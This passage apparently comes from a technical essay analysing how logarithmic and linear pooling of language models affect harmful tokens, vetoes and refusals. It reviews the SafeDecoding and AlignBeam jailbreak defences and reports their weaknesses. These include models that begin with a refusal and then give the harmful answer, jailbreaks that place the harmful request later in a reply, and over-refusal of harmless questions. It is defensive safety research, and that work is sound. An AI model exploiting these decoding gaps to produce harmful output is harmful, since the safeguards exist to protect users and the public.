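Equality holds when every component with positive weight gives x a probability of exactly ε. The bound also applies to a set of harmful tokens if their total probability is at most ε under every component. This follows from the same inequality that keeps Z below one.

The increase can be large because Z can be tiny. If each model in the example gave the other's preferred token a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand, the harmful token would reach 94%. Unequal weights reduce the effect. With the original probabilities and a weight of 0.8 on the harmless model, the harmful token gets 0.6%.

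Some increase would be reasonable if the forecasts came from trusted experts who ruled out different outcomes. But when two developers have each trained a model to avoid a token, the models' disagreement about other tokens is no reason to produce that token more often. Of the kinds of agreement in the table, this one seems to me to raise the most serious practical objection to the logarithmic pool.

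The bound can be used as a check. If every component keeps harmful tokens below 0.1% and the developer wants the pool to keep them below 1%, a Z of at least 0.1 guarantees it. When Z is lower, the program could switch to one model or to the linear pool, which never gives a token more probability than the highest any component gives it. It could also cap known harmful tokens after pooling.

However, capping every token at its highest component probability would be a poor solution. In the toy case, it would return "Generally" to 0.28 and split the rest equally between "Sure" and "Sorry", which gives the same distribution as the linear pool. The logarithmic pool promotes a useful compromise and a harmful token by the same arithmetic, so distinguishing them requires information beyond the probabilities.

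### Agreement about independence

Models can also agree that two features of a reply are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the probability of the other. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two events that two agents both consider independent. One agent gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The logarithmic pool keeps the events independent, but the equal-weight linear pool does not. It gives them probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, whose product is 0.358, while the probability that both occur is 0.365.

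Even when the models all treat two events as independent, the pool can make them dependent if a third event depends on both. Suppose two models treat the length and formality of a reply as independent, and the chance of a refusal depends on both. The overlap between the models' distributions over refusing and complying can differ for each combination of length and formality. Pooling whole replies multiplies the probability of each combination by its overlap. Long, formal replies could therefore become more common only because the models agree more closely on whether to refuse in them, and length and formality would then generally be dependent.

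Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool keeps a more limited class of shared independencies, those in which an event is independent of all remaining events once certain others are known. They cite a result by Genest and Wagner (1987) that, with five or more outcomes, a rule whose pooled ratios do not depend on other outcomes can preserve every shared independence only if it copies one component. Dietrich and List doubt that independence is worth preserving when it is accidental rather than a reflection of how events cause one another.

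### Agreement as a benefit to every model

Lee, Kondor and Ngo, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat unanimity as a matter of benefit. They regard each component as an agent whose welfare from an outcome x is log pᵢ(x), the log-probability it gives to that outcome. A component gains from joining the pool if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes come from the pool than when they come from its own distribution. The difference is its welfare gap:

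Δᵢ = Σ P(x)·log pᵢ(x) − Σ pᵢ(x)·log pᵢ(x)

They rewrite this as

Δᵢ = H(pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖pᵢ)

where H(p) = −Σ p(x)·log p(x) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Strict unanimity means that every Δᵢ is positive.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that two different components can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. If component i gives the first outcome probability pᵢ and the pool gives it P, the gap simplifies to

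Δᵢ = (P − pᵢ)·log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

A component gains only if the pool gives its preferred outcome more probability than the component does. The pooled probability lies between the two components' probabilities, so both lose if they prefer different outcomes, and the more confident one loses if they prefer the same outcome. For example, if two models refuse with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, their equal-weight logarithmic pool refuses with probability 0.79. The first model gains 0.08 nats and the second loses 0.25.

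Under linear pooling, strict unanimity is impossible with any number of outcomes. The weighted sum of the gaps is

Σ wᵢ·Δᵢ = Σ wᵢ·H(pᵢ) − H(L) − Σ wᵢ·KL(L‖pᵢ)

where L is the linear pool. Averaging different distributions makes the result more spread out than they are on average, so H(L) exceeds the average entropy. The divergences are never negative. The sum is therefore negative, and at least one component must lose.

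For the logarithmic pool, the weighted divergences add up to −log Z, so

Σ wᵢ·Δᵢ = Σ wᵢ·H(pᵢ) − H(P) + log Z

This can be positive, but only if the pool's entropy is below the components' average entropy by more than −log Z. With three outcomes, that is possible. The construction by Lee, Kondor and Ngo uses models that share a very likely outcome, while each also has a private outcome that it produces occasionally and the others almost never do. Here is a case with two models and equal weights:

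| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answer | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Model 1's habit | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| Model 2's habit | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.011 |

Each model gains 0.13 nats from the logarithmic pool and loses 0.23 from the linear pool. The logarithmic pool cuts both habits from 10% to about 1%, which helps if the habits are faults of individual models. The published construction needs n + 1 outcomes for n models, but three outcomes are enough for any number of models if we split the two models above into identical copies and divide each model's weight among its copies.

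In the toy case, both models lose about 0.98 nats under the logarithmic pool and 1.21 under the linear pool. Model A's expected log-probability is −0.68 under its own distribution and −1.67 under the logarithmic pool, mostly because the pool produces "Sorry" 23% of the time. Changing the weights does not help, because each model's loss grows steadily with the other's weight. The toy case therefore illustrates another theorem by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, that some sets of models cannot all gain under any positive weights.

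A pool from which every model gains also cannot amplify a shared small probability very much, because the formula for the weighted sum implies that 1/Z is less than the exponential of the average entropy whenever every model gains. In the example with the harmful token, the average entropy is only 0.009 nats, so the amplification factor could be at most about 1.01 if every model gained. The actual factor is 48, and each model loses about 4.7 nats.

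Whether everyone gains depends on what counts as a member. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that any distribution giving every outcome a positive probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of other distributions in many ways. They also show that a component can gain while one of its own parts loses. For example, a developer might merge two models logarithmically and then add a third. Both members of the final pool could gain although one of the original three models loses, and the pool would produce the same text whether it is counted as having two members or three.

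Their best-known application concerns the Waluigi effect, in which training a model towards a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. They show that if a developer raises the weight of a benevolent component while barely changing the pool, an opposing component must gain weight to compensate, unless components similar to the benevolent one lose weight. They limit the change in order to keep a pool from which every component gains, but the result needs only the limit. The opposing component's weight need not rise if the developer lets the pool move further towards the benevolent component. They caution that the components in their theory need not correspond to identifiable personas inside a trained model.

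### Is log-probability a fair measure of welfare?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo choose log-probability because training a language model maximises the log-probability of the training text. But training does this by adjusting the model, so it doesn't follow that a finished model is better off when someone changes the text to raise its log-probability.

Oddly, a model's own distribution does not maximise its welfare under this measure. Model A's expected log-probability would rise from −0.68 to −0.36 if the output were always "Sure". Concentrating the output on likely tokens therefore counts as a gain even without cooperation. In the example with the two habits, either model could gain 0.20 nats by squaring its own probabilities and renormalising, which is more than the 0.13 it gains from pooling. In the toy case, always producing "Generally" would reduce each model's loss from 0.98 to 0.59 nats. If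 we instead measured welfare by closeness to the model's own distribution, using −KL(P‖pᵢ), no model could gain from a pool.

For models tuned from a shared reference, log-probability equals the reward divided by the tuning penalty λ, plus the reference model's log-probability and a constant. A model can therefore "gain" because the pool produces more of what the reference model already favoured, whether or not this serves the objective. A developer would want to separate the reward from this effect, and could do so by using the reward alone, because the definition of a gain in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* allows any welfare function.

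The welfare gap also depends on its baseline, in which one component determines the output entirely. A component with full control will often lose by sharing it. Bargaining theory instead measures each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement. Genest discusses a parallel between logarithmic pooling and Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of these gains. For two tuned models, the untuned reference model is a natural no-agreement baseline.

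In the toy case, suppose again that the reference model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" 0.20 each and "Generally" 0.60. Each model's own reward, in units of λ, is then 1.27 lower under the logarithmic pool than under that model's distribution, but 0.01 higher than under the reference model. For both objectives, the pool is therefore only barely better than no tuning.

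## The veto: how one model can suppress a token

Two models that both assign a harmful token a low probability can still produce it often when pooled, because renormalisation scales its probability up. The logarithmic pool protects better against a token that only one model gives a near-zero probability, since a low enough value outweighs high ones from the other models. This is probably the pool's main attraction for safety. But the same rule applies to every token, so a model tuned for helpfulness can also suppress the first word of a refusal.

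### One zero or all zeros

A pooling rule has the veto property if it gives an outcome probability zero whenever at least one component with positive weight does. Zero preservation is a much weaker condition. As Koliander and colleagues define it, an event must have pooled probability zero if every component gives it probability zero. The linear pool meets this condition because an average of zeros is zero. Dietrich and List say that McConway, as well as Aczél and Wagner, used zero preservation rather than unanimity preservation to single out the linear pools.

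Zero preservation does not stop a single bad component from making a harmful token likely. If Model A (helpful) gives a harmful token probability 0.90 and Model B (harmless) gives it zero, the equal-weight linear pool gives it 0.45. The logarithmic pool gives it zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* calls this the veto effect, and *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* calls the rule pessimistic for the same reason.

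A component that assigns a token a probability of exactly zero rules it out at any positive weight, whether 0.001 or 0.9. A developer who phases out an old model by slowly lowering its weight would therefore keep all its vetoes until the weight reaches exactly zero.

Vetoes can also rule out every token. If each token has zero probability under at least one model, all the products are zero and cannot be renormalised. Dietrich and List avoid this by defining the logarithmic pool only for components that give every outcome a positive probability.

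### Soft vetoes

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because exponentials are always positive, unless the computer rounds a tiny value down to zero. A language model's veto is therefore usually soft, meaning that it makes a token less likely without ruling it out, and its strength depends on the model's weight in the pool.

Suppose that component i lowers its logit for token x by d and leaves its other logits alone. Its log-odds for x against any other token y then fall by d. (If x was already improbable, its log-probability falls by almost exactly d too.) The pool's log-odds are the weighted average of the components' log-odds, and only one term in that average has changed, so

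change in log( P(x)/P(y) ) = −wᵢ·d

The component's odds fall by a factor of exp(d), and the pool's odds fall by a factor of exp(wᵢ·d). The table gives the fall in the pool's log-odds, with the corresponding reduction in odds in brackets.

| Component i cuts the token's odds | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (d = 2.3) | 0.23 (1.3-fold) | 1.15 (3.2-fold) | 2.07 (7.9-fold) |
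| 1,000-fold (d = 6.9) | 0.69 (2-fold) | 3.45 (32-fold) | 6.22 (501-fold) |
| 1,000,000-fold (d = 13.8) | 1.38 (4-fold) | 6.91 (1,000-fold) | 12.43 (251,000-fold) |

If a component model has a weight of 0.1, cutting its odds for a token by a factor of a million reduces the pooled odds only about fourfold. To reduce the pooled odds a thousandfold, the model would have to cut its odds by a factor of 10³⁰. A safety model with a small weight will therefore usually fail to veto a token.

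*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the log-odds of a yes/no forecast as the strength of the evidence behind it. If the experts started from a common prior, their logarithmic pool is the forecast of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of theirs. A hard veto then corresponds to infinitely strong evidence, so the average stays infinite however many other experts are included. Averaging does dilute a soft veto, which is strong but finite evidence.

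Even when its weight dilutes its influence, one model in a logarithmic pool can push a token's probability arbitrarily close to zero, whereas in a linear pool the other models' contributions set a floor. Suppose two identical models give a token probability 0.20, and one of them then lowers the token's odds by a factor of a million. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the token about 0.10 and cannot go lower, because the other model still contributes half of its 0.20. The logarithmic pool gives it about 0.00025.

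A plain product passes on all of d, and the minimum rule does too if component i already gives the token the lowest probability. An anti-expert has the opposite effect because its exponent is negative.

### How truncation makes a veto absolute

Truncating each model's distribution before pooling, for example with top-k or nucleus sampling, reintroduces exact zeros. Any token removed from one model's distribution has probability zero under that model, so the logarithmic pool keeps only the tokens that remain in every model's distribution, regardless of the weights. An interface that returns only the top 100 log-probabilities creates the same veto if the program treats the missing tokens as impossible.

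With top-k sampling, the veto depends on a token's rank, which can be a poor guide to its probability. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, a top-50 list vetoes 950 of them. If one token instead has a probability of 0.9999, the list still keeps 49 others, however improbable they are.

Nucleus sampling follows the probabilities more closely. At a threshold of 90%, it would keep 900 of the 1,000 equal continuations, and only the top token in the other case. But this gives a confident model a lot of power, since a helpful model that assigns 95% probability to "Sure" would veto every possible refusal.

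In the toy case, a 90% threshold has the same effect as keeping each model's top two tokens, so only "Generally" survives in the pool. At 60%, Model A keeps only "Sure" and Model B only "Sorry", so the lists share no token and the pool is undefined. The program then needs a fallback rule, such as lengthening the lists, using only one of the models, or abstaining. The pooling rule does not determine which to use. Truncating after pooling avoids the problem but makes the vetoes soft again.

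### A bound on unsafe outcomes

Let U be a set of unsafe tokens and pᵢ(U) the total probability that component i gives them. Hölder's inequality, which earlier showed that Z is at most one, also holds if the sum runs over U alone:

Σ p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ ≤ p₁(U)^w₁ · … · pₙ(U)^wₙ

where x ranges over U. Dividing both sides by Z turns the left side into the pool's probability of an unsafe token:

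P(U) ≤ p₁(U)^w₁ · … · pₙ(U)^wₙ / Z

The pooled risk is therefore at most the weighted geometric mean of the components' risks, divided by the overlap. The earlier bound of ε/Z, for models whose risks are all below ε, is a special case. The general bound is more useful because a single very safe model lowers it. If two equally weighted models have risks of 10% and 0.001%, the geometric mean is 0.1%, and with an overlap of 0.5 the pooled risk is at most 0.2%. The linear pool's risk would be 5%. The logarithmic pool's risk equals the bound only if the models divide their probability among the unsafe tokens in the same proportions, and is otherwise lower.

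Sometimes a developer trusts only one model. The other models' risks cannot exceed one, so if the trusted model has risk r and weight w,

P(U) ≤ r^w / Z

For a risk of one in 100 million and a weight of 0.5, the numerator is 0.0001. With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.16, so the guarantee is weak even when the overlap is high.

Either bound requires a list of unsafe outcomes, but single tokens are seldom unsafe on their own. For example, "Sure" is unsafe only if a dangerous answer follows it. The inequality also holds for a pool of whole replies, where U is easier to define, but Z is then a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute exactly.

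### Vetoing safety

The division by Z is also where the protection can fail. Suppose there are only two outcomes, safe and unsafe. A safe model gives the unsafe outcome a probability of 10⁻⁴, and a bad model gives the safe outcome 10⁻⁸. With equal weights, the geometric averages are

unsafe: √(10⁻⁴ × 1) = 0.01
safe: √(1 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.0001

after rounding the probabilities close to one. Their sum is 0.0101, so the pool is unsafe about 99% of the time.

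The safe model's soft veto cut the unsafe outcome's geometric average to 0.01, as intended. But the bad model's veto cut the safe outcome's average to 0.0001, so after renormalisation the unsafe outcome has a probability of 0.01/0.0101, or about 99%. The Hölder bound does not rule this out, because it is also about 99%. A linear pool would produce the unsafe outcome only about half the time, because the bad model cannot reduce the safe model's contribution to the average.

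Giving the safe model more weight helps, but the safe outcome becomes more likely than the unsafe one only when that weight exceeds two thirds, and keeping the risk below 1% requires a weight of about 0.83. If the bad model assigned the safe outcome zero probability, no weight below one would be enough. The model with the most extreme probabilities therefore has the most influence on the logarithmic pool, and nothing in the formula ensures that this is the safe model.

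### A suppressed refusal

Refusals are the obvious place to expect a veto. Suppose further tuning for helpfulness cuts Model A's odds of "Sorry" a thousandfold, so its probability falls from 0.02 to 0.00002. Model B still gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70.

| Token | Logarithmic pool, original models | After the cut, equal weights | After the cut, Model B weighted 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
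| "Sorry" | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| "Generally" | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool almost eliminates the refusal. Even when Model B has 90% of the weight, greedy decoding starts with "Generally", although Model B alone would start with "Sorry". In the equal-weight linear pool, the probability of "Sorry" only drops from 0.36 to 0.35.

A developer therefore needs a rule that treats the two models differently if the harmless model should be able to veto answers but the helpful model should not be able to veto refusals. One option is to set a minimum for the helpful model's probabilities before pooling. In the two-outcome example, raising the bad model's 10⁻⁸ to 0.001 would reduce the pooled risk from 99% to 24%. That is still far too high, but much of the original risk came from that one extreme probability. Another option is to truncate only one of the models.

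### SafeDecoding: a veto for both models

An early safety method used truncation this way, but on both models. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *SafeDecoding* to defend language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tuned a copy of the original model on refusals of 36 harmful queries and used this "expert" for the first two tokens of each reply. At each of those steps, the program lists each model's top k tokens and increases k until the two lists have at least five tokens in common.

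The program then scores each shared token as

p(x) + 3·( p⁺(x) − p(x) )

where p is the original model and p⁺ the expert. The weights are −2 and 3, so this is a weighted sum of probabilities but not a linear pool. If Model A were the original, Model B the expert and all three tokens on the shared list, "Sure" would score −1.34, "Sorry" 2.06 and "Generally" 0.28. A negative score cannot be a probability, but greedy decoding needs only the highest score, which belongs to "Sorry".

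On Vicuna-7B, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without a defence, and at most 9% of the time with SafeDecoding. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10.

The method depends on Xu and colleagues' observation that refusals remain among the original model's top tokens even during a jailbreak. A token has to be on both lists, so the original model also has a veto. If tuning had pushed refusals far enough down its ranking, the program might find five shared tokens with no refusal among them, and the expert could not bring one back.

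### AlignBeam: a veto for the safe model only

That is a realistic worry for models tuned on medicine, finance or mathematics, which often lose much of their tendency to refuse. The method in *ALIGNBEAM*, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), pairs such a specialist with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small safety-tuned model that serves as the anchor. The program takes the anchor's 50 most probable tokens, translates them into the specialist's vocabulary and scores each one as

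α·(anchor's probability) + (1 − α)·(specialist's probability)

The method then renormalises over the tokens on the list. This formula averages probabilities, although the method is described as mixing logits. Without the list, it would be a linear pool, in which no model has a veto. The truncation gives the anchor a veto, because any token outside its top 50 gets zero probability regardless of the specialist. The specialist has no veto, because a token on the list keeps the anchor's share of the average even if the specialist assigns it zero probability.

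The veto is blunt and may not exclude "Sure", which could easily be among the anchor's top 50 tokens. The average would then decide. The translation step also vetoes some tokens by accident, because the default version drops any anchor token that the specialist's vocabulary splits into several pieces. This affects roughly 12% of anchor tokens when the two models come from different families. For one mathematics specialist, keeping the first piece instead raised refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, from 80.6% to 93.8%, so some of the dropped tokens may have been the beginnings of refusals.

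In the main experiments, the program started three replies from the three highest-scoring tokens. For each reply, it mixed the models for a few tokens, usually six, then let the specialist finish alone. A small language model then picked the safest reply. Across five specialist and base models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard part of HarmBench. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on each of two tests of mathematical and medical questions.

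Chawla and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot". The untreated models often produced incoherent text that was neither a refusal nor harmful. On AdvBench, the improvement was smaller when measured with a harm classifier, which labeled 66.5% of replies harmless before treatment and 97.2% after.

Picking the safest reply doesn't explain these gains. For Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no safety tuning, skipping that step raised the AdvBench refusal rate slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9%. Replacing the anchor with a version of the same size but without safety tuning lowered the rate to 69.4%. That is still far above the 17.5% for Llama alone, so the anchor's safety tuning accounts for only part of the improvement.

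The researchers also varied the anchor's weight α for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful requests below come from AdvBench and standard HarmBench. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless questions that look harmful.

| Anchor's weight | Harmful requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.10 | 38.0% | 17.8% |
| 0.25 | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| 0.50 | 91.0% | 20.2% |
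| 0.75 | 90.4% | 19.2% |

The levelling-off at 0.5 is expected when probabilities are averaged. If the anchor is almost certain of a token and has half the weight, that token ranks first unless the specialist is about equally certain of another. If the anchor's weight is 0.75, the specialist cannot keep the token from ranking first. In a logarithmic pool, a specialist that gave the token a low enough probability could still suppress it at either weight.

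The anchor's mistaken refusals carry over along with its correct ones. In the main run, Llama's refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. The XSTest figure is hard to interpret because the test includes harmful prompts that a model should refuse, as well as harmless ones, and the run that varied the weights gave only 24.4% at the same settings. Chawla and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to the anchor's calibration, not to the weight. LlamaGuard, a separate safety filter, refused more prompts of every kind, including 99.4% of AdvBench requests and about 34.5% of OR-Bench-Hard questions.

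### When the veto ends

Both methods let the original model continue alone after a few tokens, which ends the veto. With six mixed tokens, the specialist DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Mathematical tuning had done little to train it in what should follow "I cannot help with that". Mixing for 20 tokens made such reversals much less common but did not eliminate them. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in 31 of 250 responses under SafeDecoding. That 12% seems a lot for a safety method, although they call it rare. Counting refusal phrases misses these cases, because a reply that refuses and then complies still contains the phrase.

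Jailbreaks can exploit the same gap by placing the harmful part later in the reply. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts spread a harmful request over several sentences, AlignBeam raised Llama's refusal rate only from 13.3% to 19.7%.

Keeping the anchor involved for longer can also increase refusals of harmless questions. In a separate test on Llama with α at 0.85, going from six mixed tokens to 20 raised refusals on AdvBench from 93.5% to 97.3% and refusals of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard questions from 22.8% to 32.4%.

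## Grouping outcomes: synonyms, tokens and whole strings

A refusal can begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and a logarithmic pool treats these as separate outcomes. If two models both usually refuse but with different openings, the pool can give compliance a higher probability than either model does. Among rules that preserve unanimity, only the linear pool avoids this problem.

### Two words for the same answer

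A pool has the marginalisation property if merging outcomes into groups before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. The linear pool has this property because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums.

To test the logarithmic pool, we can split "Generally" in the toy case into two near-synonyms, "Generally" and "Broadly". Model A (helpful) nearly always uses "Generally", and Model B (harmless) nearly always uses "Broadly". Both models still give the pair a total probability of 0.28, and the pool weights the models equally.

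| Token | Model A | Model B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| "Generally" | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| "Broadly" | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| "Generally" or "Broadly" | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

If the program merges the two words before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives the pair 0.54, the same as when there was only one word. If it pools first, the pair gets 0.31, and the compromise loses its lead only because the models word it differently. Greedy decoding is affected even more, because it compares single tokens, and each of the two words now has less than half the probability of "Sure" or "Sorry".

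The size of the loss follows from the definition of the pool. For a group G of outcomes, let pᵢ(G) be the total probability that component i gives the group. Adding up the weighted geometric averages of the outcomes in G gives

Σ p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ = p₁(G)^w₁ · … · pₙ(G)^wₙ · Z_G

where Z_G is the overlap between the components' distributions within the group, each rescaled to sum to one. Merging before pooling leaves out the factor Z_G. Like Z, it is at most one, and it equals one only if the components divide the group in the same proportions. For "Generally" and "Broadly" it is 0.37. Splitting a group can therefore reduce its share of the pool but never increase it, as long as the other outcomes stay the same.

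When two models word their refusals differently, their logarithmic pool can favour compliance even though both models favour refusing. Suppose one model begins 89.9% of its replies with "Sorry" and 0.1% with "Unfortunately", while the other does the reverse. Both begin the remaining 10% with "Sure". Each model refuses nine times in ten, but their equal-weight logarithmic pool starts with "Sure" about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for the linear pool.

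The danger is smaller for models tuned from one reference model. If every reward function gives two phrasings of a reply the same score, perfect tuning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor within each model. Each model then keeps the reference model's ratio between the two probabilities, so Z_G is one for that pair. This argument doesn't apply to models from different families, which have no common reference model.

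### Choosing the level of detail

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses a case that Alex Mennen raised against logarithmic pooling. Three experts disagree about which of three outcomes, A, B or C, will happen, and their opinions balance, so the equal-weight pool gives each outcome a third. Suppose, for example, that each expert gives a different outcome a probability of 0.50 and the other two 0.25 each. If we care only about A and merge B and C before pooling, the pool gives A 0.325 instead of 0.333. The gap grows with the experts' confidence. If each expert gives a different outcome 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, merging first lowers A from 0.333 to 0.146.

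The post attributes the discrepancy to merging outcomes, because the effect of evidence on a merged outcome depends on prior beliefs about its parts. In the comments, Mennen considers another explanation, that the pool implicitly assumes a uniform prior, which merging outcomes would change. He rejects it because expressing a continuous quantity on a different scale would also change a uniform prior but doesn't change the pooled opinion. He concludes that the discrepancy comes entirely from the experts' different beliefs about B and C if A is false. That seems right, since Z_G measures exactly those differences.

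Elkin and Pettigrew define a logarithmic pool only relative to a partition, a division of the possibilities into mutually exclusive outcomes. In their example, two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. The pooled probability of "no rain" is 0.5 if the partition has only rain and no rain, and 0.515 if it separates heavy rain from light.

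One response is to choose the important distinctions in advance. Dietrich and List (2013) propose pooling the probabilities of "basic" events first, then using the results to constrain the probabilities of "derivative" events. A developer could treat refusing and complying as basic, pool the models' probabilities for those two, and then choose the wording. The pool of the two models above would then refuse 90% of the time, as each model does separately. But someone has to sort the possible openings into refusals and compliant replies, and a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal.

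### Why only linear pools ignore the grouping

McConway proved in 1981 that marginalisation is equivalent to eventwise independence, the requirement that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities that the components assign to that event. If merging outcomes makes no difference, we can merge everything outside an event into a single outcome without changing the event's pooled probability, so the result depends only on the components' probabilities for the event itself. Conversely, if nothing else affects the event's pooled probability, it doesn't matter how finely we divide the other outcomes.

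With more than two outcomes, the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation are linear pools. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof that needs only three tokens, a, b and c. Let X be the list of probabilities that the components give to a, and Y the list for b. Now suppose every component moves all its probability for a to b. The probabilities for c stay the same, so its pooled probability does too, and the pooled probabilities of a and b must have the same sum as before:

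f_a(X) + f_b(Y) = f_a(0) + f_b(X + Y)

Here f_a and f_b are the functions that turn the components' probabilities for each token into a pooled one. Unanimity preservation makes f_a(0) zero, because identical components that all rule out a must produce a pool that rules it out, and by independence their other opinions don't matter. Setting Y to zero then shows that f_a and f_b are the same function f, which satisfies

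f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y)

A function with this property whose values stay between zero and one must be a weighted sum with non-negative weights. If it also preserves unanimity, the weights sum to one.

The proof needs a third outcome, c, that stays fixed while a and b change. With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool also satisfies both requirements, because each component's probability for one outcome determines its probability for the other. The theorem therefore requires at least three outcomes, a condition that Elkin and Pettigrew do not state.

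Wagner calls the independence requirement stringent. If probabilities can take only finitely many values, such as whole percentages, the only rules that satisfy it either copy one component's distribution or always return the same distribution. Averaging fails because the average of 1% and 2% is not a whole percentage, and rounding each token's probability separately can produce a total other than 100%. Computers also round probabilities, but the errors are too small for this to matter much in decoding.

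Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a group divide a large problem into separate questions, and it prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events. But they also see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on people's opinions about that artificial combination, rather than on their opinions about snow and about wind. For a decoder, the agenda argument seems stronger than this objection, because the groups that matter, such as refusals, aren't artificial, and adding a synonym to the vocabulary shouldn't change how often a system refuses.

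### The conflict with external Bayesianity

With three or more outcomes, a pooling rule that satisfies marginalisation and external Bayesianity and preserves unanimity must copy a single component. Marginalisation and unanimity preservation leave only linear pools with fixed weights. Elkin and Pettigrew, citing Madansky, state the conditions under which a linear pool of two components gives an event the same probability whether it pools before or after learning some evidence. Either one component has all the weight, or both give the evidence the same probability, or both give the event the same probability once they have the evidence. A general rule has to work for components that disagree on both probabilities, so one component must have all the weight. In 1984, Genest described this result as a generally unacceptable consensus.

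Giving up unanimity preservation hardly helps. According to Wagner, every additional rule this allows mixes some fixed distribution q into a weighted sum of the components. If every component equals q, the pool is also q. Updating the pool on new evidence then changes all of it, but updating the components before pooling leaves the fixed share of q unchanged, so the two results differ. The only exception is a rule that ignores the components and always gives the same outcome a probability of one.

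A linear pool can avoid the conflict by shifting weight towards the models that predicted the evidence better, but its result then depends on more than the models' current distributions.

### The tokeniser as a hidden choice

In a decoder, the tokeniser determines the partition by cutting text into tokens. Suppose the vocabulary in the original toy case contains "Generally" as one token but builds "Sure" and "Sorry" from "S" and a second piece. Both models now give "S" a probability of 0.72 and "Generally" 0.28, so the logarithmic pool does too. After "S", Model A strongly favours "ure" and Model B favours "orry" equally strongly, so the pool gives each ending 0.5.

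The pooled probabilities of the words are therefore 0.36 for "Sure", 0.36 for "Sorry" and 0.28 for "Generally", compared with 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54 when whole words were tokens. The compromise, "Generally", has gone from the most probable word to the least probable, even though each model gives the three words the same probabilities as before.

The same text can also correspond to several token sequences. To combine models with different vocabularies, Chan and colleagues convert each one into a model over bytes, the units in which computers store characters, by adding the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text. Different ways of splitting a word then don't count as disagreement. But pooling one byte at a time would merge "Sure" and "Sorry" at the letter "S", as in the example above, so they try to pool the probabilities of complete strings.

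### Pooling tokens and pooling whole replies

A next-token probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text that continues with that token, so the formula for groups applies to it. If a program pools whole replies logarithmically, the weight of a first token is the geometric average of the models' probabilities for it, multiplied by the overlap between the models' distributions over its continuations. Pooling one token at a time leaves out that overlap.

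Suppose two equally weighted models both give "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Generally" 0.4. After "Sure", one describes a dangerous procedure and the other a safe alternative, so the overlap between their continuations is only 0.02. After "Generally", they mostly agree, with an overlap of 0.9. A token-level pool starts with "Sure" 60% of the time and then has to continue from a point where the models mostly disagree. A pool of whole replies starts with "Sure" only about 3% of the time.

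For a complete reply x with T tokens, including the end marker, the two probabilities are related by

P_token(x) = P_string(x) · Z / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where Z is the overlap over all replies and Zₜ is the overlap at step t, given the text so far. Every step where the models disagree divides the token-level probability by a small number. Token-level pooling therefore favours replies that pass through strong disagreements, relative to what pooling whole replies would give. This is also why a token-level pool of tuned models only approximates a model tuned on the weighted sum of their rewards.

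Linear pooling merges continuations correctly, but with fixed weights it does not condition correctly on the text so far. A linear pool of whole replies amounts to picking one model at random and letting it write everything, whereas averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights amounts to picking a model at random again for every token. Logarithmic pooling handles this conditioning correctly but does not merge continuations correctly.

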